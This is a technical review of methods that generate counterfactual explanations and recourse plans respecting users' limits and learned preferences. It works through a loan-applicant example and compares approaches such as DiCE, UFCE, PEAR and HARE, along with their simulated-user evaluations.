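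The tool produces five plans at a time by solving the problem repeatedly and excluding the plans it has already found. Users can then adjust their limits and ask for five more. Wang and colleagues give the example of an imaginary applicant, Eve, who asked for a $15,000 loan. One of the first plans would cut her loan to $9,000 and make two other changes. She then sets a minimum of $12,000, allows at most two changes, and marks changing her home ownership to "mortgage" as very easy, because she and her partner are about to move into a flat they have bought. One of the new plans combines the mortgage with a loan about $200 smaller than she requested. On a dataset with 120 features, the software found a plan in half a second to three seconds, which is fast enough for users to adjust their limits and try again in this way.

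Eve can save the plan as a signed receipt, a text file containing the time, her original data, the plan, and a hash of the model's weights (a short code that changes if the weights do). The bank signs the file with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the bank issued it and that nobody has altered it. Wachter and colleagues proposed that a counterfactual should bind the lender, and the receipt is a practical form of that proposal. It is proof of what the bank said, but whether the bank must honour it still depends on a law or a contract. The published tool runs entirely in the user's browser, so a real bank would need to sign receipts on its own computers to keep its key secret.

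Ustun, Spangher and Liu had already used an integer program in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (2018) for linear models, which, like the lender's formula, multiply each feature by a fixed weight. Their software chooses from a grid of permitted values for each feature and can apply logical rules, for example that education can only increase or that a plan may change at most one feature in a group.

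They measure cost by where a person stands in the population. In the version designed for plans given to applicants, the cost is the natural logarithm of the factor by which the share of people above them shrinks. Moving from the 90th to the 95th percentile of income halves that share, from 10% to 5%, for a cost of 0.69. Moving from the 50th to the 55th reduces it only from 50% to 45%, for a cost of 0.11. This reflects the idea that raises get harder to obtain near the top, but by default it treats the same percentile shift as equally difficult for every feature. An expert can change that assumption, and in principle the applicant could too.

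Their software can also list alternatives. After each solution, it adds a rule that excludes that combination of features, and then solves again. If the lender's applicant can change income and loan in steps of $1,000, the list contains three plans:

- earn $10,000 more (cost 1.0)
- earn $8,000 more and borrow $1,000 less (cost 1.05)
- borrow $5,000 less (cost 1.25)

No other combination exists, so the solver stops. Ustun and colleagues point out that such lists leave out the features that have to stay the same. An applicant who follows the third plan but loses $1,000 of income in the meantime scores −0.05, and the lender refuses again. The researchers suggest naming those features in the notice or building in a margin.

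### Searching near people who succeeded

Integer programs suit models whose scores are simple sums. Suffian, Alonso-Moral and Bogliolo (2024), in *Introducing User Feedback-based Counterfactual Explanations (UFCE)*, designed a method for any model that sorts rows of a table into two classes. It looks for plans that fit the applicant's limits and also resemble successful applications. In the loan example, it would work as follows:

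1. The applicant gives a lowest and highest value for each feature they are willing to change. This is the map of user ranges. Suppose it allows an income of $50,000 to $54,000 and a loan of $15,000 to $20,000.
2. The software finds approved applicants whose data lie within a set distance of the applicant's. Suppose they earn between $52,000 and $63,000 and borrowed between $13,000 and $17,000.
3. It takes the intersection of the two sets of ranges, which is an income of $52,000 to $54,000 and a loan of $15,000 to $17,000.
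4. It ranks pairs of features by mutual information, which measures how much knowing one feature tells you about the other. Independent features have a mutual information of zero.
5. It searches for plans that change one feature, then two, then three, taking the pairs with the highest mutual information first. To make a group of three, it adds another feature from the applicant's list to one of the top pairs.
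6. It rejects any candidate that the model would still refuse or that is an outlier. The outlier check compares how densely real cases surround the candidate with how densely they surround its neighbours.

If several candidates pass, the software can select the one nearest to the applicant.

To change one feature, UFCE uses a binary search, which tests the middle of a range and then discards half of it. Suppose this applicant could earn up to $70,000. The software would test $60,000, find that the lender would approve it, and then test smaller raises. When those all failed, it would return $60,000. This step uses the applicant's original ranges instead of the intersection from step 3, so only the outlier check guards against unrealistic results. In the published pseudocode, a failed test always moves the search towards higher values. That works for income but not for loan size, where lower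 amounts are the ones approved, so a developer would have to reverse the direction for such features.

When two or three features change, the software tries values only for the first, within its range, and models trained on past cases predict the others. For someone whose income rises to $54,000, the models predict the loan amount typical of similar people. This keeps the combination realistic but may not help the applicant. If higher earners usually borrow more, the models will predict a larger loan, which lowers the score. Mutual information can't solve this problem because it shows that two features are related but not which affects the other, and Suffian and colleagues don't use it to infer causes.

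The paper states that predicted values must fall within the user's ranges, but its pseudocode for pairs contains no such check. Without one, the applicant's limit on the second feature is not enforced. The benchmark results, which come from simulated limits, are therefore evidence about the program that was tested and may not apply to one that someone else writes from the paper.

### Steering a gradual search

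Another approach starts from a rough guess and improves it in small steps. DiCE, the method of Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, does this for a whole set of counterfactuals at once. It starts from random values and adjusts them to make this quantity as small as possible:

average shortfall from the wanted outcome + λ₁ × average distance − λ₂ × diversity

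λ₁ and λ₂ set how much distance and diversity count. For two plans a distance D apart, diversity equals 1 − 1/(1 + D)², which is 0 if the plans are identical and approaches 1 as they move apart. Earning $10,000 more and borrowing $5,000 less are 2.25 units apart, so the diversity of that pair is 0.91. Pairing the first plan with the mixed plan of earning $8,000 more and borrowing $1,000 less gives only 0.52. DiCE's diversity term therefore favors showing the applicant the first pair, even though the mixed plan is a smaller overall change than borrowing $5,000 less.

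Users can give DiCE a range for each feature, name the features that may change, and set weights that make changes to some features count for more. After the search, DiCE undoes small changes to continuous features one at a time for as long as the outcome stays the same, so that an applicant has fewer changes to make.

*Feasible and Desirable Counterfactual Generation by Preserving Human Defined Constraints* (Afrabandpey and Spranger, 2022) extends DiCE by taking input from both the applicant and an expert. The applicant gives each feature a difficulty value, which multiplies that feature's distance. The expert supplies rules that hold for everyone, for example that age can only rise, and that it must rise when education does because education takes time. Before each step, the software checks which way each feature would move and cancels any change that breaks a rule. This saves applicants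 from having to state the general rules and the expert from having to guess how each applicant feels about a change such as moving house.

Difficulty values have the same problem as the multipliers in the loan example, which moved the whole change from one feature to the other. An applicant may prefer to spread the change across features. *Towards User Guided Actionable Recourse* (Yetukuri, Hardy and Liu, 2023) presents UP-AR, a method that lets users say what share of the total cost should come from each continuous feature. It also accepts ranges and a ranking of categorical changes, such as finding a guarantor before a co-applicant. The paper gives the example of three people with identical data, who each asked for $8,072 over 30 months without a guarantor.

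| Applicant | Share of cost from duration | Share of cost from amount | Guarantor acceptable? | UP-AR's plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 80% | 20% | Yes | 20 months, $7,372, guarantor |
| Bob | 80% | 20% | No | 10 months, $6,472, no guarantor |
| Chris | 20% | 80% | Yes | 27 months, $5,272, guarantor |

Without these preferences, Ustun and colleagues' method gave all three the same plan of $5,669 over 25 months with a guarantor. Chris would probably be content with that, but Alice would borrow $1,703 less than she needs.

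Under the lender's formula, an applicant who wanted 80% of the cost to come from the loan would borrow about $3,800 less and earn about $2,400 more. The total cost is 1.19, somewhat above the minimum of 1.0. UP-AR would only approximate that split, because it builds a plan from random steps. At each step, a feature's chance of changing rises with the share the user gave it and falls with the cost of the step. If a user sets no shares, UP-AR uses default values from an expert.

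Random steps can also leave unnecessary changes in a plan. If the software has already shortened and reduced a loan before it adds a guarantor, the guarantor may make some of those earlier steps unnecessary. UP-AR therefore goes back through the steps with the guarantor in place and stops at the earliest point where the model approves. In one example, this changed a plan of $1,040 over 8 months into one of $1,540 over 12 months, both with a guarantor.

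### Choosing how much risk to accept

All the plans for the lender's applicant end exactly on the threshold, which keeps the required changes small but leaves no room for error. Pawelczyk, Datta and colleagues (2022) point out in *Probabilistically Robust Recourse* that someone told to raise their salary by $500 may get a raise of $499.95. If errors are equally likely in either direction, a plan that ends on the threshold of a linear model fails half the time.

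Their method, PROBE, asks users what chance of failure, r, they will tolerate, and aims far enough past the threshold to meet it. For a linear score with an approval threshold of 0, the target is:

target score = σ × ‖∇f‖ × Φ⁻¹(1 − r)

Here σ is the typical size of the errors, and ‖∇f‖ measures how steeply the score changes with the features. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. In the loan example, ‖∇f‖ is √(0.05² + 0.10²), or about 0.112. If errors of about $1,000 are typical for both income and loan, an applicant who accepts a 10% risk needs a score of about 0.14 and would have to earn $12,900 more, rather than $10,000 more. Reducing the risk to 1% raises the required increase to $15,200.

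For other models, PROBE estimates the failure rate by treating the model as linear near each candidate. It then searches in small steps, adding a penalty whenever the estimate is above r.

The user chooses r, but somebody else has to supply σ. The basic formula also assumes errors of the same size in every feature, which is doubtful here. Applicants can't be sure what raise they will get, but they decide how much to ask to borrow. If only income is uncertain, a raise of $11,300 keeps the risk at 10%, so under the basic formula this applicant would need an unnecessary extra $1,600 of income. Pawelczyk and colleagues extend the method to other patterns of error, but a developer would still need to know which pattern fits.

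A tolerance for imprecise execution also doesn't protect the applicant when the lender updates its model. *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild* (2020) derives a similar trade-off for updates, in which plans that require less effort are more likely to fail afterward. A signed receipt that the lender has to honour would protect the applicant from an update, but not from getting a smaller raise than the plan requires.

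Caution can also leave no plan that meets an applicant's other limits. Suppose income can rise by at most $4,000 and the loan must be at least $16,000. A plan with a $17,000 loan would just reach the threshold. At a 10% risk, the loan would have to fall to about $15,600, which is below the minimum, so no plan exists.

### When the limits leave no plan

A failed search means different things depending on the method. If an integer program that covers all the permitted values finds no plan, it proves that none exists within the limits. DiCE, UFCE and UP-AR can all miss a plan that exists, because they follow one path, look only near certain past cases, or stop after a set number of steps. Software that uses these methods should report that it found no plan, not that none exists. Ustun and colleagues note the same limitation in extending their own method to non-linear models, where a linear approximation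 might find workable plans but could not prove that there were none.

A proof that no plan exists can also reveal a problem with the model. In a dataset of 30,000 credit card customers, Ustun and colleagues found that some people had no plan because the model used a feature that recorded whether they had ever defaulted, and nobody can undo a past default. They suggest that a developer could replace it with a feature that records recent defaults.

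More often, the applicant's own limits are the cause. The lender's applicant cannot raise their income by more than $4,000 and wants a loan of at least $18,000. A plan exists under either limit alone, but no plan meets both, because the highest score they allow together is −0.1. Researchers in constraint satisfaction, the branch of AI concerned with meeting many requirements at once, call such a pair a minimal conflict, meaning that the limits cannot all hold but removing any one of them restores a solution. The usual remedy is to tell the user which limit to drop.

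Gupta, Genç and O'Sullivan (2022), in *Finding Counterfactual Explanations through Constraint Relaxations*, propose weakening limits instead of dropping them, which is often more than the situation requires. A designer first defines a series of weaker versions of each limit. The software starts with every limit at its weakest and tightens them in turn. It stops tightening a limit when it reaches the version the user asked for or when going further would leave no solution.

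Their example is a shopper who wants a Lenovo laptop with a screen of at least 15 inches, at least 512 MB of memory and a battery life of at least 10 hours. The only match costs $2,616.99, so the shopper adds a budget of $2,000. The software treats the budget as fixed and tightens the other limits step by step. It can meet the brand, screen and memory requests in full, but it can raise the battery limit only to 2.2 hours, because no laptop meets all the limits at the next step, 4.5 hours. The shopper learns that a laptop is available within the budget if they accept 2.2 hours of battery life instead of 10.

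Few people would consider that a small concession. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that another laptop in the list, a 14-inch Lenovo with a battery life of 4.5 hours for $1,899, may be closer to the original choice. Their method missed it because battery life came last, so it alone had to change to resolve the conflict. If the software had started with battery life, it would have reached 4.5 hours, then reduced the screen to 14 inches and found the Lenovo. The order in which the software takes the limits therefore ranks how much each one matters, and the user should set it.

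The loan example has the same feature. With changes in steps of $1,000, software that tightens the income limit first keeps it at $4,000, so the applicant would have to accept a loan of $17,000. If it starts with the loan, it keeps the $18,000, and the applicant would need a raise of $6,000. The raise has a slightly lower total under the distance formula, 1.10 against 1.15. But if the applicant's employer has a fixed pay scale, relaxing the limit won't produce the extra $2,000, and the formula can't distinguish this limit from one that the applicant would give up for a good enough offer.

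A system that handles conflicts well would therefore prompt the user to identify which limits are negotiable and relax only those. In this case, it would show the applicant that the lender would approve $17,000 with a $4,000 raise, but that $18,000 would require their income to rise by at least $6,000.

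## How a system learns preferences from choices, rankings and words

Locks, ranges and multipliers work only if applicants can describe their situation in terms the software can use, and few people can put a number on how hard one change is compared with another. Other methods show people explanations and infer what they want from their reactions. Depending on the method, the person answers yes or no, makes a choice, ranks a few options, or writes a sentence.

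### Yes-or-no verdicts

In *Preserving Causal Constraints in Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers*, Mahajan, Tan and Sharma (2019) ask people only whether a counterfactual is feasible. They distinguish global feasibility, which covers what is true of everyone (nobody gets younger), from local feasibility, which adds one person's circumstances, such as family ties that keep them in a city. Developers can write simple feasibility rules as formulas. Rules that involve several features at once are harder to write down, so the method learns them from people's judgments of examples.

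It starts with a variational autoencoder, a neural network in two halves. The first half compresses the applicant's data and the wanted outcome into a short list of numbers, and the second expands that list into a changed application. Once trained, the network produces a counterfactual in a single pass, with no new search for each applicant. Training minimises this sum:

distance from the original + λ × shortfall from the wanted outcome + a term that keeps the compressed numbers close to a normal distribution

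People then label a batch of the network's counterfactuals, with 1 for feasible and 0 for infeasible. Training continues with an extra term for each labelled example:

λₒ × (label − similarity)², where similarity = exp(−‖new counterfactual − labelled counterfactual‖²)

Similarity is 1 if the two counterfactuals are identical and approaches 0 as they become more different. If the applicant rejected a plan, producing it again incurs the full penalty λₒ, while a very different plan incurs almost none. If they accepted it, the penalties are reversed. The network therefore learns to produce plans closer to those the applicant accepted and further from those they rejected.

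If someone rejects a plan to earn $8,000 more and borrow $1,000 less, the system can't tell from the "no" which part was the problem. The formula also barely distinguishes between plans with slightly different amounts, because Mahajan and colleagues scale each continuous feature to run from 0 to 1. If incomes in the data range from zero to $200,000, a plan with an income $10,000 lower than the rejected one is only 0.05 away and still incurs 99.5% of the penalty.

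The number of answers needed is a bigger obstacle. In the tests, where a preset rule supplied the answers, the network needed about 100 of them to respect a single rule in nearly 80% of cases. A refused applicant is unlikely to answer that many questions. A lender could pool answers from many people to learn global rules, but if it also pooled personal limits, one applicant's family ties would restrict the plans shown to another.

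### Choosing one plan from a few

PEAR, the system that De Toni and colleagues built, needs fewer answers because it starts with a formula for what each action costs. Changing feature k from s to s′ costs:

wₖ × |s′ₖ − sₖ| + the sum of wⱼₖ × sⱼ over the related features j

The weight wₖ works like the multiplier in the loan example, except that PEAR has to estimate it. The second part lets one feature affect how hard another is to change. Suppose the difficulty of getting a raise is 3 minus the applicant's education level, which is currently 1, and getting a degree has a difficulty of 1.5 and lifts that level to 2. Getting the raise first gives a total difficulty of 2 + 1.5 = 3.5, while getting the degree first gives 1.5 + 1 = 2.5.

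This is less demanding than a causal model. The system needs only a judgment the applicant can make, whether a degree would make a raise easier to get, and not a prediction of whether the degree would increase their income. A developer still has to specify which features are related.

PEAR keeps a probability distribution over the weights and updates it each time the user picks a plan. The update assumes that the chance of picking a plan is proportional to exp(−λ × cost), so people usually pick the lowest-cost plan but sometimes don't. In the loan example, suppose that either changing income or changing the loan is twice as hard for this applicant as the default, and that the two possibilities are equally likely.

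| Plan | Cost if income is hard to change | Cost if the loan is hard to change | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earn $10,000 more | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| Borrow $5,000 less | 1.25 | 2.50 | 1.88 |
| Earn $8,000 more and borrow $1,000 less | 1.85 | 1.30 | 1.58 |

PEAR shows the first two plans and the applicant picks the smaller loan. With λ = 1, someone who finds income hard to change would make this choice 68% of the time, and someone who finds the loan hard to change would make it 18% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that income is the hard one to change rises from 50% to 79%, so one careless choice doesn't determine the conclusion. A second, equally informative answer would raise the probability to 93%.

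To decide which plans to show, PEAR estimates how much the applicant's favourite from each possible set would cost them, a measure called the expected utility of selection. It builds the set one plan at a time. Earning $10,000 more has the lowest average cost, 1.50, so PEAR adds it first. Adding the smaller loan would cut the expected cost to 1.13, because the applicant's favourite would cost 1.25 in one case and 1.00 in the other. Adding the mixed plan would cut it only to 1.43, so PEAR adds the smaller loan, even though the mixed plan has a lower average cost. The best question offers plans that suit different kinds of people, so the answer shows which kind this applicant is.

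After each answer, PEAR simulates the first step of the applicant's chosen plan and bases its next question on the result. This lets it learn how one change affects the difficulty of another, for example that a raise is easier to get after a degree. If the simulated step is enough for approval, PEAR goes back to the applicant's real data.

A two-part search produces the plans. A network trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a program for good results, suggests which feature to change and to what value. Monte Carlo tree search then uses these suggestions to build plans step by step, mostly exploring the promising ones. A plan gets no reward if the model would still refuse the applicant. Otherwise, its reward shrinks as its expected cost grows. After the last question, the same search produces a final plan using the average of the estimated weights, but users can stop sooner if they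 like a plan they have already seen.

### Comparing whole counterfactuals

A cost formula may not fit the way a person decides. *HARE* (Kancheti, Vigneswaran and colleagues, 2025) does not use one, partly because people may only discover their preferences when they see the options. In its example, someone with an income of 100 and a credit score of 20 says they would rather change their income. A system that applied this preference literally might recommend an income of 150. But an income of 110 with a credit score of 25 would also succeed, and the same person may well prefer it.

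HARE works as follows:

1. Any existing method supplies a first counterfactual.
2. The software generates variants around it, pushing them in different directions while keeping them approved and within any hard constraints.
3. It moves each variant back towards the applicant's own data until the model only just approves it. In the loan example, earning $16,000 more and borrowing $8,000 less would shrink to earning $5,000 more and borrowing $2,500 less.
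4. The applicant compares two variants. The winner meets the next one, and so on until one is left.
5. The applicant accepts or rejects the winner. If they reject it, it becomes the centre of a new set of variants.

By default, the applicant answers up to 30 questions in five rounds. Each round compares six variants through five comparisons and one verdict, which lets people reject a winner that only beat worse plans. Kancheti and colleagues also recommend letting people abstain from a comparison, and their software can accept new hard constraints as people notice them.

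HARE's published algorithm carries only the winning plan from one round to the next. It doesn't fit a personal distance measure, although the paper's introduction describes it as learning one. It can therefore cater for preferences that PEAR's formula can't express, such as those of someone who would accept either a large raise or a much smaller loan but dislikes doing a bit of both. But it learns less from each answer, because comparing two plans doesn't change how it rates any others. A mistaken answer also eliminates a good plan for the rest of the round, whereas PEAR would treat the answer as weak evidence. Step 3 leaves every plan on the approval threshold, with no margin for error.

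*From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) proposes asking users for both hard constraints and a ranking of their preferences before the search, then refining the constraints through further interaction. It assumes that people answer truthfully, since false answers would probably get them a plan that doesn't suit them.

### Ranking a few rules

Greco and colleagues apply preference elicitation to if-then rules, such as "if income is below $55,000 and the postcode is flagged, the model refuses". These rules give reasons for an output instead of proposing changes. The researchers first replace the outcomes in the training data with the model's own outputs. Software then searches for combinations of conditions that always go with the same output in that data. For each applicant, it collects the rules that describe their case and match the model's decision. There may be dozens, so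 the applicant ranks a few and the software infers how they would rank the rest.

It does so with an additive utility, a score that adds up separate contributions:

U(r) = the weights of the features that rule r mentions + w_s × support + w_c × confirmation − w_l × length

Support is the share of all cases that the rule covers and gets right. Confirmation is the share of cases with this outcome that meet the rule's conditions, minus the share of other cases that do. Length is the number of conditions divided by the largest number possible. The weights cannot be negative and must sum to 1.

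If the user ranks the rules r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, the software looks for weights that reproduce the order with as much room to spare as possible:

maximise ε, subject to U(r₁) ≥ U(r₂) + ε, U(r₂) ≥ U(r₃) + ε, and so on down the ranking

This is a linear program, which standard solvers handle quickly. The margin ε is the smallest gap in utility between neighbouring rules. If the margin is large, small changes in the weights would not change the order.

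A simplified case shows how much a ranking leaves undetermined. Suppose only support and length matter, so that U = w × support − (1 − w) × length, and a rule can have up to four conditions.

| Rule | Conditions | Support | Length | Utility if w = 0.3 | Utility if w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.25 | −0.115 | −0.025 |
| r2 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.75 | −0.345 | −0.075 |
| r3 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.50 | −0.200 | 0.000 |

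The user sees r1 and r2 and prefers r1. This means 0.2w − 0.25(1 − w) is at least 0.6w − 0.75(1 − w), so w is at most 0.556. The user hasn't seen r3, which beats r1 only when w is above 0.4545. The user's preference is therefore consistent with r3 being the best explanation, if w is between 0.4545 and 0.556, or with r1 being the best, if w is lower.

The linear program's output doesn't show this uncertainty. The gap between r1 and r2 is 0.5 − 0.9w, which is largest when w = 0. So after one comparison, the program uses that weight, as if the user didn't care about support at all, and recommends r1.

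Greco and colleagues therefore also sample from all the weights that fit the ranking, using a procedure known as hit-and-run. From a point inside the permitted region, the software picks a random direction, finds where a line in that direction leaves the region, and jumps to a random point on the line. Repeating this covers the region evenly, and the software collects 10,000 sets of weights. It can use them in two ways:

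- It can average them into one set of weights. In the reduced case, the average w is about 0.28, so r1 still comes first.
- It can list every rule that comes first for at least one sample. That would give both r1 and r3, with r3 first in about 1,800 of the 10,000 samples.

The average did better in tests with simulated users, but the list better reflects the uncertainty that remains after a single comparison, and it can be used to choose the next question. If the user prefers r1 to r3, the matter is settled. If they prefer r3, w must lie between 0.4545 and 0.556, less than a fifth of the original range. In the published method, users choose which rules to rank, and the suggested number is 7 to 12. Choosing the questions with a rule like PEAR's might reduce that number.

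Some rankings don't fit any weights. Ranking r1 first, r2 second and r3 last requires w to be at most 0.556 for the first preference and at least 0.714 for the second, so the best margin the program can find is negative (−0.04). The ranking is still reasonable, because the user may prefer either a very short rule or a very general one to a compromise, and a weighted sum of support and length can't represent that.

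The inferred weights also don't reliably show what a person cares about. In the paper's worked example, a simulated user ranked ten of the 15 rules that covered a tumour sample classified as benign. The user's largest true weight, 0.157, was on length, but the program gave length a weight of zero. Eight of the ten ranked rules were equally long, so the ranking contained little information about that weight. The program also gave support a weight of zero and confirmation 0.180, when the true weights were 0.114 and 0.003. No ranking could have separated support from confirmation, because for rules without exceptions, confirmation is support divided by the share of cases with that outcome. The top five rules under the inferred weights still matched the user's true top five. A system can use such weights to order explanations, but it shouldn't tell people that the weights are their priorities.

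### Using terms the person knows

Preferences can also concern vocabulary. A doctor may want to read about ventricular abnormalities on an ECG, while a patient may want to read about an irregular heartbeat. *Biasing Rule-Based Explanations Towards User Preferences* (2025) uses a knowledge graph, a network of concepts that links specific terms to broader ones, such as "PhD" to "higher education". Each user gives every concept a weight between 0 and 1 for how familiar or useful it is. For each condition in a rule, the software takes the highest weight among the original term and the broader concepts above it, then averages these weights across the conditions.

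The paper's example is the rule that people with a PhD who work more than 65 hours a week have a high income. A general reader gives "higher education" 0.9 and "overtime" 0.85, so the rule scores 0.875 and the reader sees it in those words. An expert gives "PhD" 0.7 and the exact number of hours 0.9, so the rule scores 0.8 and the expert sees it in the original terms.

This method builds new rules that can make broader claims than the originals, whereas the method of Greco and colleagues selects rules without altering them. For example, "higher education" also includes people with a bachelor's degree, whom the original rule didn't mention. By default, the software drops candidates that cover fewer than half of the relevant cases or are right about fewer than 70% of the cases they cover. It then multiplies a measure of accuracy by the familiarity score and keeps the rule if the product is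 high enough. With a threshold of 0.6, it would keep a rule with an accuracy of 0.80 and a familiarity of 0.90, but discard a more accurate rule with scores of 0.95 and 0.50.

The method also assumes the weights are already known. In its tests, ChatGPT produced them by rating concepts in the role of a medical expert or a patient. Few real patients would rate every concept in a graph, so a working system would probably have to infer the weights from choices or rankings.

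### Limits stated in conversation

Most people would find it easier to explain their situation in ordinary language than to rank rules. *ReasonX* (2026) notes that by 2018 Sokol and Flach had built Glass-Box, a tool that answered questions by voice or chat. The clearest starting point for current systems is TalkToModel, which Slack, Krishna and colleagues present in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (2022). In TalkToModel, a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, translates the user's question into a short command in a formal language similar to the database language SQL. Separate software runs the command on the model being explained and reports the result.

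A user might ask how a diabetes model's predictions for patients over 30 would change if their body mass index rose by 10. The software selects those patients, raises their body mass index by 10 and runs the model again. Its reply repeats the conditions it used ("age greater than 30"), so the user can see how it interpreted the question. When a user asks which features mattered, the software computes several explanations, compares how faithful they are to the model and shows the most faithful one.

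The language model can only produce commands that are valid in the formal language, because the software sets the probability of any other continuation to zero. But a valid command may not match what the user asked. The best translator that Slack and colleagues tested got 64% to 77% of questions exactly right, depending on the dataset, but only 24% to 51% of those that combined operations in a way absent from its training data. Language models have improved a lot since then, but such errors still matter because the user gets an accurate answer to a different question.

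TalkToModel also can't pass a user's personal limit to its counterfactual command, which takes only the cases to explain, the number of counterfactuals and the desired outcome. An applicant could type that their income can't rise by more than $4,000, but the command has no input for that limit. The counterfactual tools in two recent systems have the same gap. The one specified in *SimXAI* (2026) accepts a case, a target outcome and a number of suggestions, and the one in *Explanation Navigator* (2026) accepts only a case. *SimXAI* also documents conversational agents losing track of earlier messages, which could include a limit the applicant mentioned at the start.

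*Explanation Navigator* lets users test their own changes. The applicant could set their income at $54,000 and try a loan of $19,000, then $18,000, then $17,000, which the lender would approve. This takes three attempts with two features, but with ten, the applicant would be doing by hand the search the software is meant to do.

The closest existing design explains timetables and degree plans instead of model outputs. In *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces*, Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2026) consider a student who asks why a system recommended a cybersecurity course over one in computational finance. The system turns the question into a constraint that the plan must include computational finance. A solver then looks for a plan that meets this constraint and is at least as good as the recommended one. If there is none, it finds a minimal set of requirements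 that can't all be met together. The software arranges these requirements in a graph, with a worded reason for each, and a language model turns the graph into a paragraph.

In principle, the same approach would suit the lender's applicant. "Why can't I have $18,000 if I earn $4,000 more?" contains two constraints, and the integer programs used for recourse could show that these conflict with the approval threshold. Existing software could receive such constraints. *ReasonX* lets users add and withdraw formal constraints on an explanation, and returns results that they can use in the next query. The paper also describes UGCE, a 2025 method by Fragkathoulas and Pitoura that updates an explanation when the user revises a limit, instead of starting again.

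The translation is the harder part. *Let's Have a Conversation* (2026), on language-model agents for planning problems, gives the example of a school principal who worries that a new timetable would bring disruption and earlier starts. That worry has to be turned into a quantity before a solver can use it. The loan applicant's words can be just as unclear. Suppose they say they can earn at most $4,000 more and would "rather not" borrow less than $18,000. If the language model treats both as hard constraints, no plan satisfies them. If it treats the second as a soft preference, the software finds a plan with a $17,000 loan. A better language model won't remove this ambiguity, because the applicant may not have decided how firm the $18,000 minimum is.

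A system can reduce the risk by showing people its interpretation before acting on it. *From Weights to Words* (2026) does this for preferences learned from choices. After each choice, the software shows what it would infer in plain language, and the person confirms or edits the statement. The corrections shift the starting assumptions for estimating the weights. If the loan applicant picked a plan with lower spending, the system might show the inference that they find spending easy to cut, and they could reply that the other plan was simply worse. *GUIDE* (Tiwari and Jabarian, 2026) combines conversation with a Bayesian method for choosing the next question, as PEAR does for plans. Neither system was built for model explanations, and *GUIDE*'s experiments used investment portfolios and simulated users.

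### When a language model writes the explanation

A language model can also write the counterfactual itself, without a separate algorithm, usually to explain its own decision. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) has one model classify a text, edit it as little as possible so that the label should change, and classify the edited version. In one variant, the model first identifies the main reason for its original answer and then edits the relevant words. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) stresses that the final step needs a fresh conversation, because the earlier answer could otherwise bias the new one.

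With this approach, users can add a personal limit just by typing it into the prompt, but nothing forces the language model to follow it. An integer program, by contrast, can't use an option that the software has deleted. A language model also can't determine another model's approval threshold without querying that model. Earning $4,000 more and borrowing $2,000 less sounds as reasonable as earning $4,000 more and borrowing $3,000 less, but the lender would refuse the first and approve the second. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) evaluates the recourse that language models offer when they explain denied requests.

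*Agentic Search for Counterfactual Recourse under Fixed LLM Budgets* (2026) combines the two approaches. A language model proposes changes to the applicant's features, and the software checks each proposal against the supplied constraints and the real decision model, rejecting invented plans before the applicant sees them. Like DiCE, the search can still miss a workable plan, because it covers only what the language model proposes within a fixed budget.

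## What tests with simulated users show

Researchers have tested most of the methods that accept limits or learn preferences on simulated users instead of people. Tests on people are rare throughout the field. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI, of which 128 (0.7%) tested a method on people. They searched titles and abstracts for phrases such as "user evaluation", so they probably missed studies that used other words, but even ten times as many studies would be 7% of the total.

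Recourse is especially hard to test. De Toni and colleagues point out that a realistic trial needs people who feel a machine has treated them unfairly in a decision that affects their lives. Existing datasets don't help much either, because they record applicants' incomes and debts but not which of these the applicants could change.

To build a simulated user, a researcher invents some hidden facts, writes a rule that turns them into answers, and chooses how to score the result. In the loan example, the hidden fact might be that income is twice as hard to change as the loan. The program would choose between plans by adding up the difficulty of their changes, with income weighted double, and the researcher would score the final plan using the same weight. The method under test would receive only the choices. Scoring is easy because the researcher knows the user's exact preferences, which is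 never true with a real applicant, but the score depends on what the researcher invented.

### Finding plans within stated limits

The simplest simulated users only state limits. Suffian and colleagues used them to test UFCE, the method that searches near successful applicants, on 50 cases from a bank-loan dataset. They capped the increase in each numerical feature at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of its median absolute deviation. The median absolute deviation for income was 50.1 in the dataset's units, so the cap on income increases ranged from about 10 to about 50.

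The test compared three versions of UFCE, which change one, two and three features respectively, with DiCE and Actionable Recourse, the integer-programming method of Ustun and colleagues. An explanation counted as feasible if the model would approve the changed application, and the change passed an outlier check and stayed within the user's limits. The table gives the share of the 50 cases in which each method found a feasible explanation.

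| Cap on each feature | UFCE, one feature | UFCE, two features | UFCE, three features | DiCE with limits | Plain DiCE | Actionable Recourse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16% | 36% | 60% | 30% | 8% | 6% |
| 40% | 18% | 42% | 74% | 38% | 10% | 10% |
| 60% | 24% | 58% | 88% | 40% | 12% | 10% |
| 80% | 34% | 74% | 94% | 52% | 18% | 20% |
| 100% | 38% | 88% | 96% | 56% | 16% | 16% |
| Average | 26.0% | 59.6% | 82.4% | 43.2% | 12.8% | 12.4% |

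The three-feature version of UFCE does about twice as well as DiCE when both are given the same ranges. It appears to do more than six times as well as plain DiCE or Actionable Recourse, but that comparison is less fair because neither method was given the ranges, and methods rarely stay within ranges they haven't been given. Suffian and colleagues only checked those methods' results against the ranges afterwards. At the tightest cap, Actionable Recourse produced a plausible result in 49 of the 50 cases, but only three of those results stayed within the ranges.

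The scoring also favours UFCE. Its software rejects outliers using the same check that the researchers used to score plausibility, while DiCE has no such filter. Every explanation that the two- and three-feature versions returned counted as feasible, so their feasibility percentages only measure how often they returned an explanation. The feasibility test may also have been lenient, because the paper's wording requires only 30% of an explanation's changes to come from the user's list. A "feasible" result could therefore still break some of the user's limits, and UFCE's published pseudocode for the two-feature version allows this.

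Suffian and colleagues attribute UFCE's lead to its use of mutual information to choose which features to change together. The experiment can't confirm this, because UFCE also differs from DiCE in where it searches, how it sets values and how it filters results. Testing UFCE with randomly paired features would have isolated the effect of mutual information.

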